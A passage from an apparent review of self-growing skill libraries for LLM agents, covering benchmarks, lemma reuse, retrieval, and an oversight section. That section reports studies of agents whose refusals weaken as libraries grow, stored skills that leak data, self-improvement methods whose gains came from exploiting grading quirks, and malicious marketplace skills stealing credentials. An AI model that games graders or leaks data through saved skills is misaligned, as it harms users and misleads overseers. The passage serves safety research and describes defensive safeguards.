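Two smaller experiments, both using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write skills for office tasks, offer evidence on how to generalise skills. In one, the model wrote its skills from one, three or five versions of a task. Success fell from 56.7% with one version to 23.3% with three and 27.8% with five. The researchers think the model left out useful details to make its instructions fit every version. OptSkills did benefit from comparing problems, but it first grouped them by mathematical structure.

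In the other experiment, the model revised its skills over four rounds. When it learned only from its own attempts, success rose briefly and then fell sharply. Success kept rising when a teacher that could consult the human-written skills gave the model hints. Zhong and colleagues conclude that repeated revision needs new information from outside. This fits the earlier CoEvoSkills results, where self-checking alone hardly improved the skills.

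### Moving from practice to harder tasks

SkillEvolBench tests whether agents can reuse skills on tasks that are more than new versions of ones they have already seen. It has 180 tasks in 30 families, each built around one procedure. In one family, the agent must collect all the records from a web service that returns them one page at a time. The agent learns from three tasks in each family, and its software updates the library using a summary of each attempt and feedback from a verifier. The library then stays fixed for three harder tests. In one, a broader request hides the need for the skill. Another offers a shortcut that passes superficial checks. The third requires the agent to combine the skill with others.

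Lei and colleagues tested ten models and included an unusual control, in which the agent received summaries of its earlier attempts in the same family instead of skills. The table gives average success on the harder tests. All but the last figure are calculated from the scores without skills and the average changes that the paper reports.

| What the agent could consult | Success on the harder tests |
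|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% |
| Self-written skills, from before any attempt | 32.1% |
| Self-written skills, revised only after failures | 32.1% |
| Self-written skills, updated after every learning task | 35.1% |
| Human-written skills, left unchanged | 32.2% |
| Human-written skills, updated after every learning task | 35.5% |
| Summaries of earlier attempts | 37.6% |

The best self-written skills added 0.4 points, or about four successes in 900 attempts, while the summaries added about 2.9 points. The models seem to have discarded details they needed later when they wrote the skills. Skills that kept what was useful in an attempt and removed only the rest should have done at least as well as the summaries.

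The human-written skills did poorly partly because the researchers deliberately left them incomplete, to give the agents something to learn. This result therefore doesn't contradict the benefits of human-written skills on the other two benchmarks.

Improvement on the learning tasks did not predict improvement on the harder tests. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 38.9% of the learning tasks without skills and 48.9% when it repeated them with a library it had built from them. On the harder tests, the same library lowered its score from 37.8% to 32.2%.

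Larger libraries didn't solve the problem either. In one experiment, every update had to add or revise a supporting file, such as a script or a template. This helped some models, but Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 35.6% without skills to 27.8% with one of the largest libraries. The extra files may have recorded details specific to the practice tasks, or made the relevant instructions harder to find.

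The study measures whether experience transfers to new tasks, but not how often each skill contributed to a solution. It also doesn't give every agent the same amount of computation. Most of the versions with memory used more computation per task than the agent without skills, so giving that agent an equal budget could only have made the comparison less favourable to the libraries.

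## How far can a growing library raise what an agent can do?

Most of the gains measured so far are small, but a mathematical argument suggests that a library could make a very large difference. Lemmas can shorten a proof so much that an agent with a fixed budget can solve a problem it otherwise couldn't. This is true even though anything the agent proves with a lemma also follows from the axioms alone, since it could write out the lemma's proof wherever it cites the lemma.

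### How lemmas shorten proofs

Suppose P is some property of whole numbers, and an agent knows only that P holds for 0 and that if P holds for x, it also holds for x + 1. To prove that P holds for 1,024, the agent could apply this rule 1,024 times. Or it could apply the rule twice to prove a lemma: for every x, if P holds for x, it holds for x + 2. Applying that lemma twice gives a second lemma, which goes from x to x + 4, and so on. The tenth lemma goes from x to x + 1,024. Proving all ten takes 20 steps, and applying the last one to 0 completes the proof. With twenty lemmas, 41 steps replace more than a million. (Mathematicians would use induction here, which is shorter still, but not every repetitive argument allows it.)

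This works only because each lemma is parameterised and holds for every x, so the agent can reuse it even within a single proof. If the agent had stored only the first case, that P(0) implies P(2), it couldn't have used it to get from 2 to 4.

Logicians have worked out how large the effect can get. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen showed how to remove every lemma from a proof in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". In 1979, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently constructed series of theorems that have short proofs with lemmas, but whose shortest proofs without lemmas grow like a tower of powers, 2^(2^(2^…)), which gets one level higher with each theorem. A tower of four 2s is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits.

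Statman and Orevkov designed these theorems to be extreme, so lemmas may shorten ordinary proofs far less. An agent could also get the same short proof without a permanent library, by proving the ten lemmas within that proof and then discarding them. Storing the lemmas saves work only if a later problem needs them too, and LEGO-Prover almost never reused its lemmas.

### Why a bigger library can lengthen the search

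The agent also has to find the short proof. Suppose a problem takes six steps, with ten choices at each step, and only one sequence of choices works. A blind search may have to try 10⁶ = 1,000,000 paths. A lemma that replaces three of the steps with one shortens the solution to four steps but adds an eleventh choice at each, so there are 11⁴ = 14,641 paths, about 68 times fewer.

If the library holds 30 skills and only one of them helps, the agent has 40 choices at each step and 2,560,000 paths to try, more than it would have with no library. On a problem where none of the skills helps, the search takes about 4,000 times longer than without the library.

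| Library | Choices per step | Steps | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 skill, which helps | 11 | 4 | 14,641 |
| 21 skills, 1 of which helps | 31 | 4 | 923,521 |
| 30 skills, 1 of which helps | 40 | 4 | 2,560,000 |
| 30 skills, none of which helps | 40 | 6 | 4,096,000,000 |

In this example, the library stops shortening the search once it reaches 22 skills. That limit depends heavily on how many steps the useful skill replaces. If it replaced five steps instead of three, leaving a solution of two steps, a library of 989 skills would still shorten the search.

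Retrieval can keep the number of choices down. If the software shows the agent only three skills, it has 13 choices per step. That gives 28,561 paths if the right skill is among the three, but 4,826,809 if it isn't, because the agent then needs all six steps. On average, retrieval leaves fewer paths than having no library only if it finds the right skill at least 80% of the time.

Language models don't search blindly. They try likely steps first, so irrelevant skills should cost them much less than this. But the same trade-off has troubled learning programs for decades. In 1988, Steven Minton named it the "utility problem" while working on PRODIGY, a planning program that used explanation-based learning. Each rule PRODIGY learned could save it some search, but the program had to keep checking whether the rule applied. With enough rules, the checking could take longer than the search it saved.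 Minton defined a rule's utility as

(average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking it

A rule that takes 2 milliseconds to check and saves 100 milliseconds when it applies has a utility of 3 if it applies 5% of the time and −1 if it applies 1% of the time. PRODIGY estimated these quantities as it ran and deleted rules with negative utility.

### Choosing from hundreds of skills

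The main drawbacks of a large library for an LLM agent are the extra text it has to read and the wrong skills it chooses. Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, measured how often two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, chose the right skill. Given a task and a list of up to 200 one-line skill descriptions, the models had to name the skill that fitted. With up to 20 skills, both chose correctly more than 90% of the time. Li's fitted curves put accuracy at roughly 70% with 50 skills and only about 20% with 200. The curves slope down gradually instead of dropping at one particular size, although Li calls the decline a phase transition.

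Similar skills caused much of the trouble. With 20 clearly different skills, both models were right every time. When Li kept the total at 20 but paired each skill with a similar one, such as "compute the average" next to "calculate the sum", accuracy fell by 18–30%. The length of the skills made no measurable difference when Li added full instructions of about 30, 100 or 300 tokens to each description.

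Confusing similar skills is a particular risk when a library grows by rewriting existing skills, because most rewrites resemble the originals. For example, `distance_2d` would have nearly the same description as a version for any number of coordinates or one with a variable exponent. Choosing the wrong version may do less harm than in Li's test, though, because the more general versions also give the right answer in two dimensions.

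One remedy is to choose in two stages, first a group of skills and then a skill within the group. With 60 or more skills, this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from about 45% to 83–85%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. Some of the errors would have been harmless in practice, because the groups contained near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", and Li counted only one as correct.

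Newer models can work with much longer lists. *SE-GoS* compares several ways of using a library of 1,000 skills on the 87 tasks in SkillsBench. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The score is the average share of each task's tests that the agent passed.

| Method | Score | Input tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole library in the prompt | 46.2% | 5.06 million |
| Embedding search | 38.7% | 3.11 million |
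| Fixed skill graph | 52.4% | 3.67 million |
| SkillDAG | 55.3% | 3.62 million |
| SE-GoS | 59.4% | 3.45 million |

Pasting all 1,000 skills into the prompt worked better than embedding search for all three models. Apparently, leaving out a skill the task needs does more damage than crowding the prompt. The comparison doesn't include an agent without skills, so it doesn't measure the benefit of having a library.

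The last three methods link related skills in a graph. The fixed graph starts from the skills whose text matches the task and passes part of their score along the links. A link to `distance_2d` can therefore bring up the map-reading skill from the ambulance example, even though that skill's description doesn't mention distance. *SkillDAG* gives the agent the graph as a tool to search. Each search lists the matching skills, the skills linked to them and any that conflict with them, and the agent can add or remove links as it works. SE-GoS instead updates the graph between runs. It adds links between skills that appeared together in successful attempts, halves the weight of links to skills that searches keep returning but agents never use, and rewrites descriptions that made useful skills rank too low.

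In ALFWorld, the simulated household, the model MiniMax-M2.7 won 74 of 140 games with the fixed graph and 94 with SkillDAG. Most of that gain seems to come from letting the agent run its own searches rather than from the graph, since it won 87 games when it could search but saw only embedding matches. Adding the graph's links brought this to 89, and letting the agent edit them brought it to 94. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2 Codex, the fixed graph and SkillDAG both scored 93.6%.

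These systems weaken the case for a hard limit on library size. When the collection in *SkillDAG* grew from 200 skills to 2,000, the share of tasks with a needed skill in the top five search results fell only from 78.2% to 74.7%. But people had written those skills for many different purposes, and a library of 2,000 rewrites of the same few seed skills would probably be harder to search.

### When a skill pays for itself

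Whether a library is worth having depends on what it costs as well as what it saves. It breaks even when

number of uses × saving per use > cost of making, checking and keeping the skills

The right side covers every skill, including those that failed the admission check and those that nobody ever used.

Suppose each attempt to write a skill takes 5,000 tokens and one attempt in ten passes the check. Each stored skill then takes 50,000 tokens to produce. If the agent ever uses only one stored skill in five, that comes to 250,000 tokens for each skill it uses. If each use saves 10,000 tokens, the agent must use the skill 25 times to recover those tokens. If skill descriptions also add 1,000 tokens to every task and the agent uses a skill in one task out of four, each use saves only 6,000 tokens after subtracting the descriptions, and the number of uses needed rises to 42.

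By the compression rule, which counts only length, two uses could be enough to justify a function.

On its own benchmark, LEGO-Prover used far more tokens building skills than those skills saved. The evolver used about 117 million tokens in an average run, and stored skills helped with about 32 of the 135 solved problems that its developers examined. This is roughly 3.7 million tokens for each problem a skill helped with, while the prover used about 1 million tokens per solved problem, including all its failed attempts. The evolver's figure would fall if its skills also helped with later problems.

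Counting only the tokens saved understates the value of a skill that turns a failure into a success, since the agent might not have solved the problem without it on any realistic token budget. Sharing a library can also justify skills that a single agent would rarely use. A skill that needs 42 uses to break even is worth creating if a thousand agents will each use it once, even if no agent would use it more than twice.

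### Does the growth compound?

The largest gains would come if each round of skills reduced the work needed for the next. The doubling lemmas are the ideal case, because each new lemma takes two steps to prove no matter how far it reaches. DreamCoder's progress from filtering lists to sorting them is a small, real example.

For this to continue, new skills have to save more work in making later skills than they add in searching the library. Suppose making a skill takes 100 units of work in the first round, and each further round cuts that work by 20% but adds 5 units of searching. The total falls to 85 in the second round and 74 in the third. It reaches a minimum of about 56 in the eighth round, then rises.

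*SE-GoS* shows a similar pattern, although its updates change only the links and descriptions, not the skills themselves. The first update raised the score from 52.4% to 59.4%. A second brought it to 59.8%, and a third lowered it to 54.0%, while the number of links grew from 1,118 after the first update to 1,502 after the third. The first update also helped on tasks whose records it had not used. A graph updated with records from 50 tasks scored 58.3% on the other 37, compared with 52.9% for the fixed graph. *SE-GoS* recommends running the update only once.

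A weak verifier can stop the growth much earlier. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studies seven methods that keep the model's weights fixed and improve an agent by repeatedly changing its prompts, skills, notes or software and keeping the versions that score higher. The paper argues that these methods stall because their scores don't show which changes are improvements.

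One study tested whether good skills can be picked out from one or two runs each, as these methods normally do. A model wrote 100 skills for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, and each skill was run many times to estimate its true quality. Given two skills, a single run of each identified the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Language models that read the full record of a run did no better. About 30% of the skills made the agent worse, but such skills made up 62% of those that passed the one- or two-run check. The 62% figure is very uncertain, so the check may have been useless rather than harmful.

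Errors like these build up because the system keeps whichever version was luckiest. Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks, and someone tests ten useless skills on 20 tasks each. The best of the ten will appear to raise the score by about 17 points. If the system adopts that skill and repeats the process, its recorded score can keep rising even though the agent hasn't improved. Zeng and colleagues found this in 16 runs of two methods. The recorded gains reached 6.9 to 9.0 points, but when the researchers retested every version eight times per task, the gains ranged from −3.2 to 0.4 points.

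The researchers also examined cases where these methods produced large gains. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, adding a single sentence to the original prompt recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The sentence typically exploited a quirk of the grading, such as accepting an answer only in one format. After the researchers fixed the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. So repeated selection can accumulate a detectable improvement, but the large gains it found came mostly from flaws in the test.

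These experiments cover only methods that don't change the model's weights, and the tests of individual skills used only Terminal-Bench. Zeng and colleagues point out that systems whose programs get an exact, repeatable score, such as their speed on a graphics chip, have improved steadily over many rounds. A proof checker checks correctness just as consistently, but it doesn't measure whether a lemma will help with later problems.

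Without such information, a library can also drift away from useful tasks. If four out of five rewrites of a useful skill are useful, and useless skills never lead back to useful ones, only about a third of the fifth generation will be useful. LEGO-Prover's problem statements and requests kept the evolver's work relevant to the benchmark, which is another reason to doubt that it could have kept producing useful lemmas without them.

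Even with a perfect verifier and only relevant skills, the model's limits remain, because a library can contain only skills that some model thought of. An agent that never thinks to state its lemma for every x gains little from proving a thousand separate cases. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, choosing the best of 100 skills separately for each task would have raised success by about 3.3 points after correcting for luck, so better selection could have helped only a little in that round.

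### Shared lemmas in the large proofs of 2026

Several teams of agents completed very large computer-checked proofs in 2026, showing that lemmas written by AI can support many further layers of work. In August, Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, following a human proof. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems in 11 days and used about 29,500 of them in the final proof. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem, said the result shows that such proofs are "now robust enough to be built upon".

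The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. Its developers describe its key idea as a single tree of mathematical statements connected by Lean proofs (DAPLab, 2026). The agents used the tree to decide what to prove next. The platform also stores a plain-language description of each theorem so that agents can find and reuse it, and Anthropic says this led to a simpler route to the proof. But the platform also coordinated the agents and made Lean run faster, so the success can't be attributed to reuse alone.

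About 97% of the theorems ended up in the final proof, whereas only about 6% of LEGO-Prover's lemmas even reached the prompt of a successful attempt. This is probably mainly because the agents planned backwards from a goal, which makes their theorems closer to LEGO-Prover's requests than to its rewrites. The 97% measures relevance rather than reuse, because a theorem counts as used even if the final proof depends on it only once.

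The agents also limited what they shared. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, about 533,000 further lemmas appear only in individual proof files, or about 18 for each shared theorem. Keeping these lemmas out of the shared collection made it much smaller, though agents may have proved some facts several times as a result. Before work began on a shared statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early. LEGO-Prover had no such check on its requests.

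The project also did little to generalise its results. The agents proved several of the deepest theorems only in the special cases that the argument needed, and Anthropic notes that most of the code isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. This was sensible for reaching one goal, but it makes the theorems less useful for other proofs. The proof itself relied heavily on general results that people had already written, building on Mathlib and adapting 106 files from two earlier projects, including Buzzard's.

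All this took about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) hope to spread such computation across many people by letting the public contribute their own agents' work. In a small trial, Anthropic researchers with three personal subscriptions used the platform to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days.

The company Axiom Math formalized a larger proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the agents began with a blueprint of the human proof. The result contains 2.05 million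 declarations, including definitions as well as theorems. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, people chose the goal and the main steps, so neither project shows a library expanding by rewriting its own skills.

A week later, Axiom released a formalisation that it did design for reuse. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* covers a reference work on algebraic geometry, about 7,500 pages long, in some 16 million lines. Axiom says the classification is organised around one theorem, whereas the new library is valuable for its definitions and lemmas, which many later proofs can import. Agents translated and proved the material, but hundreds of mathematicians had spent two decades deciding what it should contain and how general each statement should be.

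## What does a self-growing library change for oversight?

An agent that passed its safety tests in January can behave differently in June even if nobody has retrained its model. The weights are the same, but the agent now retrieves skills that didn't exist when evaluators tested it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the output of such an agent as

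y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here θ is the model's weights, x is the task, and M(x) is what the software retrieves for that task from the agent's store of past experience. M(x) changes as the store grows, so the same model can respond differently to the same request. Li therefore treats the library as part of the agent's state.

An agent's behaviour can change suddenly as its library grows. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that saved its past cases, and gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that the agent had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had then learned to associate refunds with good ratings. This agent stored records of cases rather than general procedures, but one bad lesson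 could probably change a skill library in the same way. If the researchers had tested only at rounds 50 and 100, they would have missed the problem for 40 rounds.

### Testing before release and afterwards

A test with an empty library shows how an agent behaves before it has saved any skills. Evaluators can also let the agent practise on simulated tasks and then test it with the resulting library, although real users' tasks will produce a different one. Because the measured gains in ability from these libraries are mostly small, testing with an empty library probably doesn't underestimate most agents' abilities by much. It may be a worse guide to whether agents will still refuse harmful requests as their libraries grow.

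The EU has rules for models that change after release. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers of the most capable models can meet the safety requirements of the EU's AI Act. Developers may comply in another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission has had the power to enforce the requirements since 2 August 2026.

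The Code has no separate rule for skill libraries, but several of its provisions could apply to them. Developers who sign it commit to the following:

- They test each model with methods that bring out its full abilities. Examples include giving it tools, more computation or better scaffolding, the software that surrounds the model.
- They write a safety framework that describes when they will run additional, lighter tests. The triggers may include elapsed time, more computation or new affordances, such as access to tools.
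- They update their safety report to the EU's AI Office if a change materially undermines their reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. One of the examples is "access to additional tools".
- If they make such a change deliberately and release it, they complete the update and a full risk assessment first.
- They update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's abilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed.
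- If they offer their own AI products, they monitor the model as part of those products.

Developers already report some of the methods they use to bring out a model's abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with the Code's requirements. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results from five attempts per task in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These methods show what a model can do with more effort during the test, but not what it could do with a library that had grown for months.

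If a developer releases an agent with a new set of tools, the Code's provision on deliberate changes clearly could apply. It is less clear what should happen when a customer's agent writes its five-hundredth skill overnight. Perhaps no single skill is a material change, but all 500 together could be, and the developer may not know about any of them. The Code's safety chapter also covers only model developers, not the companies that build agents with their models. Model developers are expected to consider the software in which others are likely to use their models, but they can't foresee every skill.

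A developer could still use the Code to set a clear rule. The developer's safety report has to include the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold. These could include the library passing a certain size, or the agent writing its first skill for sending data to other computers.

### Why a library can be easier to oversee than a model

A reviewer can read, correct or delete a stored skill, compare it with an earlier version, and test it separately. If the library also records where each skill came from, the reviewer can trace a fault in one skill to the skills derived from it.

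Suppose a reviewer finds the faulty `distance` function that always takes a square root. If the agent rewrote it in four directions and then rewrote each result in four directions, the function has 20 descendants. A record of each skill's seed would let the reviewer find all 20, even those whose code no longer resembles the original. A record of which tasks used these functions would show which past answers might be wrong.

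A reviewer who knows what has changed can also choose better tests. Random tasks can easily miss a dangerous new skill that the agent rarely retrieves, but the reviewer can write tasks that call for it. It is much harder to work out which tasks to test after a small change to a model's weights.

Removing a skill is less reliable once it has spread. Other users may have copied it, the agent may have built new skills from it, or a developer may have used it to train the model. Restoring an old version of the library wouldn't undo any of these. A person can also read a skill's written instructions without knowing how a model will interpret them in an unfamiliar situation.

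### Problems that are hard to find by reading skills

Large skill libraries take too long for a person to read. At five minutes per lemma, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 47 weeks to read LEGO-Prover's whole library. This hardly matters for LEGO-Prover, because Isabelle checks the proofs and using a lemma doesn't change anything outside them. It matters more for skills that operate a computer, which can delete files or send messages and usually have no proof that they are safe.

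Testing skills separately doesn't reveal harms that arise only when an agent combines them, and even a small library allows many combinations. SimSkill's 150 skills form 11,175 pairs. For example, one skill might collect customer records to prepare a summary, while another publishes files on a public page. Each is harmless alone, but an agent that ran one after the other could publish the records.

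A general skill can also carry a gap from one setting to another. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool to find personal information in customer data, using a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. When the agent later used it on medical data, the tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient. All users of a shared tool like this have the same gap, but one correction can fix it for everyone who updates their copy.

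Checks for correctness can miss unsafe side effects. A tool for unpacking archives might handle ordinary archives correctly but fail to check where it writes the files, so a malicious archive could overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Shao and colleagues used this as one of 25 test cases, each covering a different type of security weakness. In each case, the agent first received a harmless task that it could build a tool for, then a similar task that might involve a security risk.

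Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. The tool was vulnerable in 34.5% of these tasks, and in another 31.0% the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary precaution. Inspecting the tools would therefore have missed nearly half of the failures. The 65.5% rate doesn't show how much danger reuse adds, because an agent that wrote new code for the second task might have made the same mistakes. The researchers also chose the cases to expose weaknesses, so the rate would probably be lower in ordinary work.

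### Can a harmful request affect later tasks?

Suppose a user asks an agent to write a setup script that also sends private settings to an outside address, and to save it as the standard one. Weeks later, a colleague asks for the standard setup script. The agent retrieves the saved skill and leaks the settings again, although the second request was harmless.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested how often this happens. They wrote 25 sequences of 21 tasks. In each sequence, the agent first attempted 18 tasks, alternating between three harmful ones and three related harmless ones, and its software updated the skill library after every three. The agent then received three harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers deleted everything except the library between tasks, so harm could carry over only through a skill.

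In a test of 21 combinations of agent software and skill-writing methods, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7, every combination stored unsafe skills. In a new session, 19 retrieved at least one of these skills, and 15 then caused harm. Agents without a growing library almost never caused harm.

On average, agents with growing libraries caused harm in 13.1% of the final tasks. The rate fell to 1.5% when harmless practice tasks replaced the harmful ones. The method for writing skills also made a large difference. With EvoSkill, the rate was between 25.3% and 30.7% for each of the four agents. With SkillOpt, the main judge found no harm in the new session, even though the agents had stored some unsafe skills.

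Half of the practice tasks were harmful, far more than most agents are likely to encounter, but a few such tasks may be enough to raise the rate of harm. In a separate experiment with two of the combinations, the rate rose from 16.0% with no harmful practice to 35.3% after three harmful tasks and 41.3% after nine. The starting rate was much higher than the 1.5% average with harmless practice, so these two combinations may not be typical.

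Measuring only whether a library makes an agent more useful would miss that it can also lead the agent to complete more harmful tasks. The growing library increased the number of harmless practice tasks completed in 15 of the 21 combinations, and the number of harmful tasks completed in 17.

### Harmless practice can weaken refusals

An agent may become more willing to carry out harmful requests even if it has practised only harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues had agents practise harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. The software saved short workflows or lessons from these tasks and retrieved three of them for each new task. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests. With one of the two methods for saving experience, the agents carried out a larger share of these requests in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven models on three benchmarks.

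To check whether the longer prompts were responsible, the researchers replaced the retrieved lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful web requests that five of the models carried out with the other method, which adds lessons as the agent works.

| Model | Before practice | With retrieved lessons | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
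| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra instructions had little effect, so the content of the lessons must explain most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues argue that the lessons describe how to complete a task but not when to refuse one. Retrieving more lessons at once made the agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless.

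Some of the increase came from better ability rather than greater willingness. In some household tests, an agent behaved safely without the lessons and unsafely with them. Between 18% and 39% of these cases, depending on the model, happened mainly because the lessons helped the agent format its answer correctly. Formatting errors had previously kept it from completing the task.

Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a coding agent. It initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, with its saved strategies in the prompt, it refused 54.4%. It fulfilled 20.6% of the harmful requests, up from 0.6%, and neither refused nor fulfilled the remaining quarter.

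These findings are compatible with the low rate of harm that Mao and colleagues measured after harmless practice, because Mao and colleagues tested the finished libraries on harmless requests, while Zhao and colleagues used harmful ones. Harmless practice seems to make agents more likely to comply with harmful requests, but it rarely leads them to cause harm when the request is harmless.

### The risks of shared skills

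Agents can also install skills that others have published. In October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation took over the Agent Skills standard from Anthropic. Angie Jones reports in *Agent Skills* (2026) that more than 70 agent platforms support the standard. In seven months, users of one popular registry listed over 1 million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times. Jones doesn't say how many of these skills agents wrote themselves, so we can't judge from the total how common self-growing libraries are.

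Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which attackers placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace. The skills stole access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and login details saved in browsers. A self-growing library could make such a skill harder to remove if an agent used it as a seed for new skills.

Agents are poor at spotting hidden malicious code by themselves. Shao and colleagues made 371 test samples by inserting such code into popular open-source projects, then asked agents to turn the samples into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of them.

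Honest developers also struggle to make skills safer. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, collected 84,200 skills from GitHub and about 750,000 recorded changes to them. Only 35.2% of the skills told the agent how to check its work, and 49.6% explained what to do if something failed. The sample left out skills with few recorded changes, so these figures may not apply to skills that developers published and then abandoned.

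The researchers then ran two automated scanners on skills before and after 876 changes that developers had made to improve security. One scanner found fewer serious risks after 133 of the changes and more after 110. The other found fewer after 95 and more after 64. Most changes didn't affect either scanner's count. A scanner can miss a real improvement if it doesn't recognise the original danger, but these results suggest that labelling a change as a security fix is weak evidence that it made the skill safer.

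Skills can also change soon after someone approves them. In the same study, 83.1% of successive changes to a skill came within a week of each other. A safety review is therefore useful only if the agent keeps using the version the reviewer tested.

### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Mao and colleagues developed a system called SafeEvolve that checks skills both when an agent writes them and when it uses them:

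1. A model reads each new skill and its history, gives it a risk score and marks any unsafe passages.
2. A second step deletes or narrows those passages, without adding anything. The software keeps the edited version if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise, it stores the original with a record of the review.
3. When the agent looks for a skill, the software ranks the candidates by their usefulness and risk.
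4. If a task causes harm, the software counts it against every skill the agent retrieved for that task. It retires a skill once the evidence against it reaches a set limit.

A gentler version, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts an edited skill only if the agent can still complete a set of harmless tasks with it. Otherwise, it moves the original skill to a reversible quarantine.

The researchers compared these systems with two existing security tools for OpenClaw, the agent software tested here. SecureClaw checks and tightens an agent's settings against fixed rules, while ClawKeeper adds safety skills, plugins and a separate program that monitors the agent. They also tested a version of SafeEvolve with usefulness as its only criterion. Each row of the table covers 150 harmless tasks in a new session, 75 for each of two methods of writing skills.

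| Safeguard | Tasks in which the agent retrieved an unsafe skill | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve, judging usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve reduced the number of tasks with harm from 32 to 6, but also reduced completed tasks from 80 to 61. SecureClaw did almost as well on safety, with 7 tasks with harm, and the agent completed 90. SafeEvolve's main advantage was that the agent retrieved far fewer unsafe skills, which could matter if the agent later moved to software without SecureClaw's protections.

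SafeEvolve's last step depends on someone or something noticing the harm. In the experiment, a model judged every task. In ordinary use, a leak might go unnoticed for months, and the skill that caused it would still have a good track record.

Simple instructions can help too. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent that its saved strategies were for reference only and that it had to make its own decisions. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Telling agents to assess outside code for safety before turning it into a tool had a larger effect, raising the best model's refusal rate from 7.3% to 69.0%, but that model still accepted nearly a third of the malicious samples.

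Zhao and colleagues tried storing examples of refusals along with the other lessons. This reduced unsafe behaviour, but it also made the agents refuse some harmless requests.

Researchers and companies have proposed or adopted other safeguards with less evidence:

| Safeguard | How it could work | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | The library stores each skill's seed, author and test results | SafeEvolve uses a skill's history, but Mao and colleagues didn't test the effect of the history separately |
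| Permissions for each skill | `distance` may calculate, but can't read files or use the internet | Jiang and colleagues discuss trust levels and isolated execution as ways to control skills |
| Staged release | A few agents try a new skill before the others receive it | SafeEvolve-UP tests quarantine, but not gradual release |
| Human approval | A person reviews a skill before other agents can use it | The company Brainlabs does this, but Jones reports no measurements of its effect |
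| Re-testing after changes | The software reruns safety tests when a skill changes | Huang and colleagues call for such tests; SafeEvolve-UP reruns only harmless tasks, to check usefulness |
| Security scans and checks at reuse | A program scans new tools, and a model checks them again before each new use | Shao and colleagues propose this but didn't test it |

Restricting permissions could make human approval practical for large libraries. A rewritten skill could start with only the permissions of its seed, and a person would have to approve any new ones. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 skills in a week and 20 of them need a new permission, such as sending data or deleting files. A reviewer could examine those 20 closely, while automated tests covered the rest.

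This wouldn't prevent every dangerous combination. If one approved skill can read customer records and another can publish files, an agent could still use them together to leak the records. To prevent the leak, the software would also have to track where the data came from and block private records from reaching the skill that publishes files.
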